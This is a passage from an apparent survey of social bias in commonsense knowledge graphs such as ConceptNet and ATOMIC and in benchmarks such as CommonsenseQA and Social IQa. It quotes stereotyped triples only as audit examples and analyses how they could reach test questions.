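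The review also covered only material from ConceptNet. About two thirds of ATOMIC 2020 comes from the original ATOMIC, and nobody appears to have audited ATOMIC's own triples for prejudice. Researchers who build on ATOMIC often cite the audit by Mehrabi and colleagues instead. Fang and colleagues warn that ATOMIC 2020 may contain biases about gender, occupation and nationality, and *Dense-ATOMIC* (2022), which adds missing links to ATOMIC, includes a similar warning. The Mehrabi audit measured ConceptNet and GenericsKB, so it gives a reason to suspect bias in ATOMIC but no direct evidence of it.

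A similar audit would find little in ATOMIC, because it would search for group names and ATOMIC calls people PersonX and PersonY. This anonymity offers some protection against prejudice, since a crowdworker who describes PersonX as lazy isn't describing a nationality. But a crowdworker who pictures a man when PersonX repairs a car and a woman when PersonX cleans the kitchen may still write different tails for the two events, and a search for group names would miss this.

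*Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reports that a check of 100 triples from ATOMIC10x, the variant of ATOMIC written by GPT-3, found nothing seriously harmful apart from one triple with adult content. But a sample of 100 can easily miss an uncommon problem. If 1% of the triples were prejudiced, there would be about a 37% chance that the sample contained none of them.

Sotnikova, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Stereotypes in Generative Text Inference Tasks*, tested a version of COMET trained on ATOMIC. They replaced PersonX with people from particular groups in everyday situations, as in "A Cuban person needs help", and judged the model's continuations. About 28% of the plausible continuations matched a stereotype that the annotators knew. The figure was similar for two versions of GPT-2 trained on other datasets instead of ATOMIC, so ATOMIC is unlikely to be the main source.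 Stereotypes were especially common for social class and politics, which the ConceptNet audit did not include as categories.

### How a stereotype could become a question

A prejudiced triple has to pass several filters before it can affect a test. The table applies CommonsenseQA's rules to five triples that Mehrabi and colleagues found.

| Triple | Could it lead to a CommonsenseQA question? |
|---|---|
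| (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest) | No. Talmor and colleagues dropped RelatedTo. |
| (grandmother, CapableOf, forward numerous annoying prayer emails) | No. The tail has more than four words. |
| (church, UsedFor, brain washing) | Unlikely. UsedFor produced at most 1.2% of the questions. |
| (politician, CapableOf, tell lies) | Yes, if *politician* has at least two other CapableOf tails. |
| (church, AtLocation, child molesters) | Yes, if *church* has at least two other AtLocation tails. |

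The audit's best-known example, which gave the paper its title, could therefore never have reached CommonsenseQA. But CapableOf and AtLocation together produced more than half of the questions, and triples about what a group supposedly wants could enter through Desires. Mehrabi and colleagues don't break down their results by relation, so it is unclear how many polarized triples were eligible. Many of them probably belong to RelatedTo, Synonym and FormOf, which make up most of ConceptNet.

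An eligible triple can supply a question's answer key or one of its distractors. If *tell lies* is the answer key to a question about what a politician might do to win an election, a model gets credit for choosing the stereotype. If a crowdworker instead picks *tell lies* as a distractor for a question about passing laws, a model loses credit for choosing it. Crowdworkers could also avoid the stereotype, since they were free to write a harmless question or pick another distractor. Nobody has reported how often each of these happened.

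Stereotypes reach other tests by different routes. LAMA uses the volunteers' sentences without rewriting them, so no question writer can soften them, but its limit of one word per answer excludes *tell lies* and *brain washing*. Crowdworkers wrote every answer in Social IQa, so any prejudice there is more likely to come from them than from ATOMIC's tails. CoCo uses ATOMIC's tails directly, but its questions are about PersonX and PersonY, so they seldom connect a quality with a social group.

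### What studies of the questions have measured

There is little direct evidence about stereotypes in the finished test questions, and the clearest figure concerns how often men and women appear. In *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025) found 179 CommonsenseQA questions containing *he*, *man* or *his*, and 49 containing *she*, *woman*, *her* or *hers*. The true gap may be slightly larger because the search included *her* but not *him*.

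This is disparity in representation, and ConceptNet is probably not the main cause. The question writers chose the pronouns, and ten of them wrote most of the test. One question that Kraft and colleagues quote has a man working on a sculpture, and another has a woman washing clothes. Two examples are too few to show a pattern, and a word count can't show whether the answers depend on stereotypes.

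Kraft and colleagues also included Social IQa in a wider comparison of 20 tests. They used a program to match names in the questions to Wikidata entries and look up each person's gender, occupation and religion. This works for trivia questions about famous people, but the characters in Social IQa are invented and usually have only a first name, so a match between a character called Alex and somebody in Wikidata is a coincidence. The resulting occupations and religions are of little use for describing the test.

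Kraft and colleagues also read the papers behind 30 popular tests. Only three clearly pointed out social biases in their data, and the papers on CommonsenseQA and Social IQa were not among them. Neither of those two papers described the annotators' backgrounds, so the researchers couldn't investigate whether those backgrounds had shaped the questions.

An, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SODAPOP*, used Social IQa to look for prejudice in BERT. They trained the model on the test, took 50 scenes with a question about how to describe somebody, and inserted 220 names typical of different ethnic groups and of men or women. They generated new distractors by changing up to three words of the correct answer. Distractors with the word *violent* misled BERT about 4% more often, in relative terms, when the name was typical of African American women than when it was typical of European American women.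 Distractors with *funny* or *outgoing* had the opposite effect. The differences were small but too consistent to be chance.

These results describe BERT rather than Social IQa, since An and colleagues wrote the revealing distractors themselves. BERT's internal representations of names also differed by gender and ethnicity, which suggests that the associations came at least partly from its original training text. The experiment does show a limit of Social IQa's ordinary score. A model can answer every original question correctly and still be more likely to choose an answer that describes a person as violent when she is a Black woman, because the original options seldom include such an answer.

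No published study seems to have rated the questions and answer keys of CommonsenseQA, Social IQa, LAMA or CoCo for stereotypes. Researchers could do this fairly cheaply by searching the questions for the 329 group names and for terms for class, age and disability, then asking people from varied backgrounds whether the answer marked correct depends on a prejudice. For now, the claim that ConceptNet's stereotypes distort test scores is an inference from the graph's contents.

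### Whether a test should record common beliefs

Common sense includes knowing what other people think. Someone who has never heard the stereotype that lawyers are dishonest will miss the point of many jokes and may not understand why a lawyer takes offence. On this view, a graph of common knowledge should include widespread stereotypes, and a test that leaves them out measures only part of what a model knows about people.

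*Dishonesty* is a fair answer to a question about what people often accuse lawyers of, but if the question asks what lawyers are like, the same answer presents the accusation as fact. ConceptNet doesn't separate beliefs from observations, and (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest) could record either. A template that turns such a triple into a plain statement will present it as fact, even if it records only a belief.

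A triple's presence in the graph also doesn't show that many people share the belief. A single volunteer may have contributed the triple about the grandmother and her prayer emails. People also differ in which stereotypes they know. When Sotnikova and colleagues compared three annotators' answers on whether a continuation contained a known stereotype, all three agreed only 21.8% of the time. In one continuation, a Latin American parent got pregnant again. Some annotators recognized a stereotype about large families, and others had never come across it. A test builder who wants to record common beliefs would have to ask people how common each one is.

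The answers would also need updating because, as Sakai and colleagues point out, what one society regards as common sense can later count as prejudice, and societies differ on which is which. They see an advantage in having a model write the questions, since new versions are easy to produce. But they concede that regular updates don't remove the bias, and that some prejudice may appear only when a question is combined with its options.

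*ProtoQA* (2020) tests models on the most typical answers to everyday questions, so it measures popular belief. Its makers still excluded questions whose right answer requires a gender stereotype, such as the idea that only girls play with dolls, and questions about what men or women would be embarrassed to do. They could not consistently remove milder cases, such as questions that assume everybody is heterosexual, from the training set.
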